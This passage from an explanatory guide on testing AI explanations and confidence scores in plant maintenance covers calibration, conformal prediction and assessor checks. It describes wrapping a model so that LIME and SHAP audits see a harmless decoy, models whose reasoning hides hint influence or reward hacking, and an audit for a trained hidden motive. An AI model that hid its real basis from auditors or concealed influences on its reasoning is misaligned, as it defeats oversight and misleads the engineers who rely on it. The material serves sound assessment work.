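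Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods that share an assumption can share its errors. Developers can also train a model for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that lets them set how much the explanations disagree. This gives users more consistent explanations, but a buyer can't treat agreement as an independent check if the supplier has trained the model for it.

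### Hiding what drives a model

The errors described so far were unintentional. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a supplier could deliberately hide the real basis for a model's outputs from customers and regulators who can submit cases to the model but cannot look inside it.

The altered copies of a case that LIME and SHAP feed to the model look different from real data. A supplier can exploit this by wrapping the model in a program that decides whether each case is real. The program sends real cases to the model the supplier wants to use and altered copies to a harmless one, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless model. For example, if a supplier's pump model relied on the logger type, the supplier could have the altered copies scored on vibration instead, and the explanation would show vibration as the reason for the score.

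Slack and colleagues tried this with models that decided only by race or gender, along with a harmless model that depended on one irrelevant input. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack stopped race or gender from ranking first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the wrapped model built to fool SHAP still gave the same output as the original.

| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same output as the original (SHAP attack) |
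|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

LIME was easier to fool, and the version built to fool it reproduced the original model's outputs every time. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool because its contributions have to add up to the output, which tends to spread them over several inputs. When the harmless model used two irrelevant inputs instead of one, the attack on SHAP succeeded in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

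A tester can exploit weaknesses in the attack. A wrapper built to fool LIME did not work against SHAP, so running both methods might expose it. The wrapper must also recognise altered cases, and when Slack and colleagues made it bad at this, race appeared in both methods' explanations again. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a software defence. A plant can use a simpler one by changing the real equipment instead of the data. For example, a technician can fit a portable logger to a healthy pump and watch the score. The readings are genuine, so the wrapper is unlikely to treat the case as artificial, and a jump in the score would show that the logger affects it.

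### Reasons that a language model states

Nobody can directly read how a language model reaches an answer, so researchers check its written reasoning by looking for behaviour that contradicts it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists signs of unfaithful reasoning, including reasoning that defends the same answer to two logically opposed questions, steps that contradict the conclusion, and answers that change because of a hint in the prompt. It found that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

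The hint test is one way of changing the inputs. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one option. If the answer changes to that option, the hint influenced it, and the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length and detail are not signs of honesty. Training that rewarded only correct answers slightly raised the rate at which models mentioned hints, then stopped helping. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this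 less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. A model's maker and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the overall rate was 53.9%. Engineers give such hints without noticing, for instance by writing "I think it's the coupling" before asking for a diagnosis.

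The result also depends on whether the tester checks the thinking text or the final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. Part of the gap may exist because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an engineer who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

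All these rates depend on the marking method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints where the user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. A supplier's faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the marking method is stated, and small differences between models are not meaningful.

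In other tests, the result varied with the content. In a study by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that whether the answer changed depended heavily on the task. If corrupting the steps doesn't change the answer, the steps didn't produce it.

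Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can still be very useful for monitoring, because it may correlate with dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't exactly mirror the model's computation. This is true when the reasoning reveals a problem, but an absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence. Suppose an engineer's remark determines the diagnosis in half of all cases, and the reasoning mentions the remark in 25% of those cases and in no others. If the reasoning mentions the remark, the engineer knows it mattered. If it doesn't, the chance that the remark determined the diagnosis is still 0.375 / 0.875, or 43%, only slightly below the original 50%.

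### Translating internal activity into text

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how informative GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is. Anthropic's interpretability team has responded by moving effort into tools that examine activations, the numbers inside a model while it runs.

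The natural language autoencoder is the best documented of these tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes building one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals, so the descriptions must carry information about the activations. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

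Another way to test a description is to edit it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the related words to match, then converted both descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, but it is better evidence than a plausible description alone because it shows that the description's content affects what the model writes.

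The training does not directly reward truth, and the descriptions contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Broad themes were more often right than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred at several points in the text was more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, because they had nothing to compare with claims about what the model was "thinking". They also do not treat the results as calibrated, so a sign that appears in 20% of descriptions does not mean a 20% probability.

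Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained a model to pursue. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, so even with the tool it failed at least 85% of the time. Anthropic advises confirming findings by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each set of activations it reads, so running it on every step of a long job would take too much computation.

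A more basic objection to such translations is that they may be based on the input text rather than the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier tools of this kind and found that on some tasks the translator did equally well when it saw only the text. A translator that is predicting what a model would probably make of the text can produce a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably score well on their own accuracy tests. The couplet experiment partly answers the objection, and so does the hidden motive case, since the auditor had no access to the training data that had taught the model the motive.

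Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A plant's supplier can use these tools to investigate a language model, but an engineer should not accept a translated "thought" as the reason for a recommendation.

### What a buyer can ask for

EASA leaves open how to show that an explanation is valid, so a buyer or safety assessor can start by asking the supplier which explanation method it uses, with what settings, and what value it substitutes for a missing reading. They can then ask for test results on the plant's own cases, because results on other data may not carry over. For a language model, the supplier should provide hint test results, explain how it scored them, and state whether engineers will see the thinking text or only the answer. Because faithfulness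 varies with training, the supplier should repeat the tests after every model update.

Testing a modest number of cases is enough to rule out frequent failures. If a tester changes the top-ranked input for each of the pump model's 59 alarms and all the explanations pass, the buyer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such explanations would fail. If 5% would fail, the chance of all 59 passing would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. This assumes that the alarms are typical of later ones and do not all share a single cause.

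Many suppliers will not hand over the model, which excludes some tests but not all.

| Test | What the tester needs | Possible if the supplier withholds the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Change an input and watch the score | Permission to submit altered readings | Yes |
| Compare LIME with SHAP | Permission to submit altered readings | Yes |
| Move a real sensor or logger | Access to the equipment | Yes |
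| Give a language model a hint | Permission to submit prompts | Yes |
| Plant a known answer | The explanation method and a model to train | Only on a substitute model |
| Randomise the learned numbers | The model itself | Only on a substitute model |
| Shuffle labels, or remove and retrain | The training data and process | Only on a substitute model |
| Translate internal activity | The model's activations | No |

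Young ran every trial through an online service without needing the models' weights, so an assessor could test a plant's assistant the same way. The assessor should first ask each question several times without a hint, because a model whose answers vary at random will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance. An assessor can use a substitute model to show that an explanation method is unsound, but not that the supplier applied a sound method correctly.

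For tests that need the model itself, the supplier can run them and show the results, or let an independent assessor run them under a confidentiality agreement. An independent assessor is worth paying for where the consequences of failure are serious. Submitting cases from outside will catch most honest mistakes, but Slack and colleagues built their attack to defeat that kind of inspection. An assessor who could read the code would find the wrapper.

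Some suppliers don't let the buyer run the model on altered readings, and show only "alarm" or "no alarm" without a score. The buyer can then do little more than move sensors and compare real pumps, and the safety case should not count the explanations as evidence of how the model works.

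## Confidence scores and calibration

The flagged pump has a score of 0.81. A tested explanation shows the engineer which readings produced that number, but not how far to rely on it. If about four in five pumps with that score have a failing bearing, the engineer has a strong reason to act. Many models, however, produce scores between 0 and 1 that nobody has compared with actual outcomes.

### What a calibrated score means

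Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which about 80 should be correct. They write the condition as

P(output is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a version of calibration for yes/no conditions, which fits the pump model better. Of all the pumps with a score of p, a share p should have a failing bearing. The two versions differ for pumps that the model does not flag. In this version, a score of 0.03 means a 3% chance of a failing bearing, and so a 97% chance that "no alarm" is right. An engineer needs to know whether the screen displays the 3% or the 97%.

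Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. If 100 pumps each have a failure score of 0.81 and 81 of them are failing, the score is perfectly calibrated over the 100 pumps. But if 50 are of one make, with 48 failing, and 50 are of another, with 33 failing, the true rate is 96% for the first make and 66% for the second.

Accuracy is a single figure for the whole model, so the pump model's 95% accuracy cannot help the engineer choose between a pump with a score of 0.81 and one with a score of 0.02.

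A confidence score also does not measure severity. A score of 0.81 does not mean that the bearing is 81% worn, or that it will fail sooner than one with a score of 0.60. Slight wear with an unmistakable vibration pattern can score 0.95, while a bearing close to seizing can score 0.50 if its sensor is noisy. Displays that colour high scores red encourage engineers to mistake confidence for severity.

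A language model can write that a bearing is "clearly failing" without giving any number, and that confident tone is not a confidence score. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that even when the model does give a number, it is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

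### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To measure calibration, an analyst collects past outputs whose outcomes are known, sorts them into bins by score, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. A reliability diagram plots the share that were right against the average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

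Take an illustrative set of 200 outputs.

| Score | Outputs | Right | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both points lie below the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

ECE = (100/200) × 0.20 + (100/200) × 0.10 = 0.15

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 0.20 here. An engineer who acts only on outputs with a score of 0.8 faces that gap, not the average one.

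Part of any gap may be due to chance. With 100 outputs in a bin, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is almost certainly real and the 10-point gap probably is. With ten outputs, the standard error is about 15 points, and either gap could easily be chance. A plain reliability diagram does not show how many outputs each point represents. The example diagram in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds error bars, which largely solve this problem.

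The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Suppose 80 of the 100 outputs scored 0.6 had been right, and still only 60 of the 100 scored 0.8. A single wide bin would then hold 200 outputs with an average score of 0.70 and 140 right answers, so the ECE would be zero. With separate bins it would be 0.20. Narrow bins avoid this cancellation but leave few outputs in each. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, shows that changing from five bins to ten in a nine-case example leaves half the bins empty. A supplier who quotes an ECE should therefore also state the number of bins and the number of outputs.

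The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence score and its outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. It doesn't require sorting the outputs into bins. The 200 outputs have a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every output a confidence score of 0.5.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate over the years but less well calibrated. The average confidence of a small, older network closely matched its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer network was substantially higher than its accuracy. They attribute this partly to training, because once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by making its scores more extreme.

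Temperature scaling corrects this after training with a single number, the temperature T. For a model with yes/no outputs it works as follows.

1. The developer sets aside cases with known outcomes that played no part in training, and leaves the model's learned numbers as they are.
2. Each score p becomes its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.8 becomes 1.39, and 0.6 becomes 0.41.
3. The developer divides every z by T. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it.
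4. The results become scores again through 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).
5. A program tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest negative log likelihood, a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened.

For the 200 outputs, the best temperature is about 3.7. It turns 0.8 into 0.59 and 0.6 into 0.53, close to the observed 0.60 and 0.50, and lowers the ECE from 0.15 to 0.02. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the same procedure for a model with many classes, where one temperature divides the raw numbers of all the classes.

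The method applies the same rule to every score, so the order of the outputs and the model's choice of class stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the method therefore cannot reduce accuracy. However, it can make a plant's existing alarm limits unsuitable. If the control room raises an alarm at any score above 0.75, none of the rescaled outputs would reach that limit, so somebody has to change it.

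Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. These two adjustable numbers let it fit both groups in the example exactly. Temperature scaling can only move the scores toward or away from 0.5, and this limitation matters when a model moves to a new site.

### Real outcomes

Temperature scaling matches scores to whatever outcomes the developer supplies, whether or not those outcomes are correct. This can go wrong in search-and-rescue robots, which photograph rubble and rough terrain and use software to mark possible victims. In *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues fitted temperatures for computer-generated, simulated and real images. They report that calibration error for detections fell from 0.927 to 0.136 overall, and from 0.942 to 0.149 on the real images. They treat anything below 0.15 as good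 enough for operations.

But the team computed the labels from file names, to save the cost of having people mark victims in the images by hand. A real image with a standard file name counted as a positive if its timestamp, divided by five, left a remainder below two. Argüello Ron and colleagues argue that the file names carry information about the search pattern, and they accept that the system needs more validation before use. Even so, the improvement shows only that the scores now match the file numbering, so a rescuer could not rely on a score of 0.9 from this system.

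A maintenance team can do better by recording the condition of every bearing it removes. But technicians open only the flagged pumps, so the records show how often high scores are right and almost nothing about low ones. Opening a few unflagged pumps during planned shutdowns fills that gap. Collecting enough cases also takes time. To confirm a score of 0.8 to within about ten percentage points, a team needs the outcomes of roughly 64 pumps with scores near 0.8, which is more than all the alarms from one round of the 1,000 pumps.

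### One per cent for every pump

If a model gives each of the 1,000 pumps a score of 0.01 and ten of them have failing bearings, the observed frequency is also 0.01 and the ECE is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the engineer decide which pump to open. In a similar example from Pavlovic, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

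The constant model lacks discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing pump has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. The constant model gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The original pump model gets 0.95 even if it reports only "alarm" or "no alarm". Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so for a yes/no output it cannot change the AUROC.

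*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) splits the Brier score into parts that measure the two qualities separately:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between scores and observed frequencies, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups lie from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on how common the condition is. For the constant model, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.0099. If the original pump model gives each pump the true average for its group, 0.16 for pumps with alarms and 0.0005 for the others, the sum is 0 − 0.0014 + 0.0099, or 0.0085.

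Both results look excellent because almost any low confidence score gives a good Brier score when the fault is rare. A buyer therefore can't judge a Brier score of 0.0099 in a sales brochure without comparing it with the Brier score from assigning one constant confidence score to the same pumps.

### The same score at another plant

At the flagged pump's plant, 1% of pumps have a failing bearing. Suppose the model's scores are well calibrated there, so 81% of pumps that score 0.81 have a failing bearing. The company then installs the model at a newer plant, where only 0.1% of pumps have one. A pump there with the same readings also scores 0.81, but the chance that its bearing is failing is only about 30%.

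The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not.

- At the old plant, the odds for this pump are 0.81 / 0.19 = 4.26.
- Before the model sees any readings, the odds for a pump there are 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101.
- The readings therefore multiply the odds by 4.26 / 0.0101, or about 422.
- At the new plant, the starting odds are 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.0010.
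- The odds for the same readings are 0.0010 × 422 = 0.42.
- As a probability, that is 0.42 / 1.42 ≈ 0.30.

The calculation assumes that failing bearings give the same readings at both plants, that healthy bearings do too, and that only the proportion of failing bearings differs. Calibration methods normally assume that this proportion also stays the same. Guo and colleagues state that the data used for fitting and testing must come from the same distribution.

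Correcting for the new plant means subtracting 2.31 from the log-odds of every score. Platt scaling can do this because it allows an added constant, but temperature scaling cannot, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. The AUROC does not show that a correction is needed. The order of the scores does not depend on the mix, so the supplier can truthfully quote the same AUROC for both plants.

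The new plant also has to know its own failure rate, which is difficult when the fault is rare. A rate of 0.1% means one failing bearing among 1,000 pumps. If the true rate is 0.2%, the score of 0.81 means a 46% chance that the bearing is failing, not 30%. The rate can also change over time at the same plant, falling after an overhaul replaces all the old bearings and rising when the manufacturer ships a bad batch.

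### When to return "undecided"

A confidence score reduces errors only if a low score changes what happens next. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) observes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. The simplest way to use the score is abstention, in which the system returns "undecided" when the score is low and passes the case to a person.

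The right confidence thresholds depend on costs. Suppose that replacing a sound bearing wastes €4,000, a failure in service costs €40,000 more than a planned replacement, and a reliable manual check costs €400. Replacing a failing bearing costs the same whenever it happens, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison.

| Action | Expected cost at probability p | At p = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pump running | p × €40,000 | €32,400 |
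| Replace the bearing | (1 − p) × €4,000 | €760 |
| Check by hand | €400 | €400 |

Leaving the pump alone is cheapest when p is below 400 / 40,000, or 0.01. Replacing the bearing without a check is cheapest when p is above 1 − 400 / 4,000, or 0.90. Between those limits the system should return "undecided". Both the flagged pump and an average alarm, which has a 16% chance of being real, fall in that range. If a check cost more than about €3,640, it would never be worthwhile, and the plant would need only one limit, at 0.09.

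If a technician with a hand-held sensor misses one failing bearing in ten, each check adds an expected cost of p × €4,000. The upper limit then drops from 0.90 to 0.45, and the flagged pump should go straight to replacement. People designing a "human in the loop" can easily overlook that a poor check makes abstention less attractive at high scores.

These limits work only if the scores are calibrated. At the newer plant, an uncorrected score of 0.95 would lead to a replacement, although the real probability is 0.65 and a check would cost less.

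Two objectives in EASA's 2024 guidance concern confidence scores. Under EXP-04, the developer should design the system so that it can indicate its level of confidence in its output, based on actual measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. Under EXP-07, it should be possible to monitor whether outputs stay within the specified operational level of confidence. EASA expects the system to compute the confidence itself, provide it alongside the explanation as needed, and record the monitoring results.

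Neither objective mentions calibration, though the guidance calls it important for surrogate models, which stand in for slower physics simulations. On a literal reading, a pump model could meet EXP-04 by reporting the same 1% chance of failure for every pump, based on the plant's failure records. A developer would have a much stronger case by setting the EXP-07 level from costs and showing that the scores are calibrated and distinguish pumps that are more likely to fail from those that are less likely to.

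### Cases handled and errors made

Raising the confidence threshold for automatic handling reduces errors but sends more cases to people. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) provides data for measuring both effects. Language models with search tools answered 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of synthetic finance and insurance documents, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. The table shows how different thresholds would have affected the handling of answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 when the folder held only relevant documents.

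| Lowest confidence accepted | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | 13 | 0 |
| 80 | 117 | 12 | 6 |
| 90 | 97 | 5 | 26 |

A confidence limit of 90 would have caught 8 of the 13 errors and required 26 manual checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers confidence scores between 90 and 100, and 21 of those answers were wrong, so no limit up to 90 could have caught any of its errors.

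A confidence threshold that works on easy cases may not work on harder ones. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the error rate among Fable 5's answers with confidence scores of 90 or above rose from 5% to 11%. Both rates may be too high, because the automatic marking sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

None of the models declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for doing so. Other models do abstain when they have the option. Heute's *KI hat jetzt Selbstzweifel*, an Austrian newspaper report from 2026, describes a Google DeepMind study in which GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and other models answered multiple-choice questions with and without the choice to abstain. They abstained more often when their internal confidence was low. Abstentions fell when the researchers raised the internal signals tied to confidence and rose when they lowered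 them. The models were in effect applying a threshold that came from training, not one that an engineer had set based on the consequences of a missed fault.

### How well language models estimate their own accuracy

Language models are now the systems most likely to give an engineer a confidence figure on request, and researchers have tested these figures widely since 2025. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models questions from six sets, including sets on general science, logic puzzles and reading comprehension.

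Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks each. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then try to settle them. After the team removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained.

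| Test | Model | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy is much wider on harder tasks. Michael and colleagues tested this with a task whose difficulty they could adjust. Models estimated how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how likely the estimate was to be correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the models were underconfident, at 80.5% against 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy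 ones. This is a problem for plants because engineers are more likely to consult an assistant on a difficult fault than on an easy one.

The 52-point gap in the conjecture test probably overstates the model's overconfidence somewhat, because the model picked the problems it was most confident about, and these will include many where its estimate was too high. The scores were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it scored at 0.75 or higher and only 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start at the top of the list.

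Some models do much better than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five of the 15 did worse than random guessing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, despite being one of the company's newest models at the time.

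*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) found a similar spread across 24,000 trials with four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best calibrated. Kimi K2 had an ECE of 0.726 and was right only 23.3% of the time, which implies that its confidence scores were close to 100% for almost every answer.

Instead of asking a model to state its confidence, engineers can use its token probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. The evidence on which is better conflicts. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma-3-4B, a small model, had an ECE of 0.783 for its stated confidence and 0.497 for its token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found the two closely matched in GPT-4o and two Llama models, with stated confidence often slightly better. They suggest that when a model has already named its answer in its written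 reasoning, the probability of the final answer is bound to be high. Many suppliers withhold token probabilities, so plants that use their models don't have this option.

### What improves stated confidence

More reasoning before the answer improves a model's confidence scores up to a point. On the lifespan task, models trained to reason had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was no better at the high setting (0.121).

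The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models are less overconfident about an answer when the prompt presents it as the user's. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. Kaddour and colleagues told the copy of the model doing the review to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

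Asking GPT-5.2 Codex to find bugs lowered its estimates for good and bad work by almost the same amount. Platt scaling of the original estimates gave far better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01. But the AUROC of those estimates was only 0.58, and rescaling cannot raise it. The rescaled scores therefore all lie near the average success rate, so they are well calibrated but hardly more informative than a score of 1% for every pump. A plant can do the same rescaling if it logs an assistant's stated confidence alongside what technicians later find, but it should measure the AUROC before relying on the result.

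Training can improve discrimination as well as calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model that acts in simulated environments, using a reward that depended on how well its confidence at each step matched the task's final outcome. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. In a separate run on recorded attempts, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step. However, in two of the three environments, a simple formula based only on step number and text length predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence.

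In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual question right. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. An assistant that gives the same wrong diagnosis of a pump fault every time an engineer asks would therefore report high confidence in it, and the engineer would find the error only by opening the pump.

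## Prediction ranges and unfamiliar inputs

A calibrated score of 0.81 means that about 81% of pumps with that score have a failing bearing, but it doesn't show how much training data the model had on pumps like this one. Suppose two pumps both score 0.50. The training data included hundreds of pumps almost identical to the first, and half of them were failing. The second is a new make unlike anything in the training data, so its score isn't based on evidence from similar pumps. The engineer should treat the two pumps differently, but the screen shows the same score for both.

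A score also applies only to a yes-or-no question, but an engineer planning a repair wants to know when the bearing will fail. A forecast of "40 days" alone does not show whether the range is 38 to 42 days or 5 to 100.

### Noise and ignorance

The first pump's uncertainty comes from noise in the process. Bearings with identical readings fail at different times because of things the sensors don't measure, such as a speck of dirt in the grease. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. More data of the same kind will not remove it, so the engineer needs a different kind of measurement, such as an oil sample. The second pump's uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data on the new make. This is epistemic uncertainty, and records from that make may remove it. While the plant collects them, somebody should judge the pump without the model.

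Some popular methods measure only one kind of uncertainty. Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, used the composition and processing of 437 steel samples to predict how much repeated stress each could withstand. One method trained 100 models, each on a different random resample of the training data, and took the range that held the middle 90% of their predictions. That range contained the true strength only 65% of the time. The models largely agreed on the average strength for a given recipe, but the spread of their predictions didn't account for how much real samples vary around that average. For the same reason, close agreement between a supplier's models doesn't prove that a prediction is certain.

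### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a range that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. It works with any model. The steps below apply it to the bearing forecast with a target of 90%.

1. The plant collects past forecasts whose outcomes it knows and which played no part in training. Suppose there are 19.
2. For each one, an analyst works out how many days the forecast was off, ignoring whether it was early or late.
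3. The analyst sorts the 19 errors from smallest to largest.
4. The analyst picks the error in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of past errors, α is the share of misses the plant will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18.
5. The 18th smallest error is 12 days, so every new forecast gets a margin of 12 days either way. A forecast of 40 days becomes a range of 28 to 52.

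The new pump's error will be the twentieth. If nothing distinguishes the new pump from the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. The chance that it lands in one of the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%, and in that case the true failure date lies inside the range. In general,

P(true value is in the range) ≥ 1 − α

The proof does not require errors to follow a bell curve or the model to be accurate. A poor model has large past errors, so its ranges are wide.

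The method needs at least 9 past errors for a 90% range, 19 for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and only an infinite range has the guarantee. The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the plant might have collected. There is about an 8% chance that the plant's particular set gives a margin that covers less than 80% of future pumps. A larger set makes such a shortfall much less likely.

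The guarantee applies to early and late misses combined, so every miss could be a bearing that fails before day 28, which is the dangerous kind. A plant that mainly fears early failure can keep the sign of each error and calculate only an earliest date. The margin is also the same for every pump, so a forecast of 5 days becomes "any time in the next 17 days", which meets the guarantee but hardly helps anyone plan.

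### The assumption behind the guarantee

The argument about the twenty places assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change how probable they are. A new lubricant or a change in production breaks this assumption.

Maintenance can also make the margin unreliable. The plant knows the true failure date only for bearings that ran until they failed, and it replaces most of the bearings it is worried about before they fail. The 19 past errors therefore come mainly from pumps that gave little warning or that nobody considered urgent. A margin based on those pumps may not suit the pump the engineer is looking at now.

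### Ranges for categories

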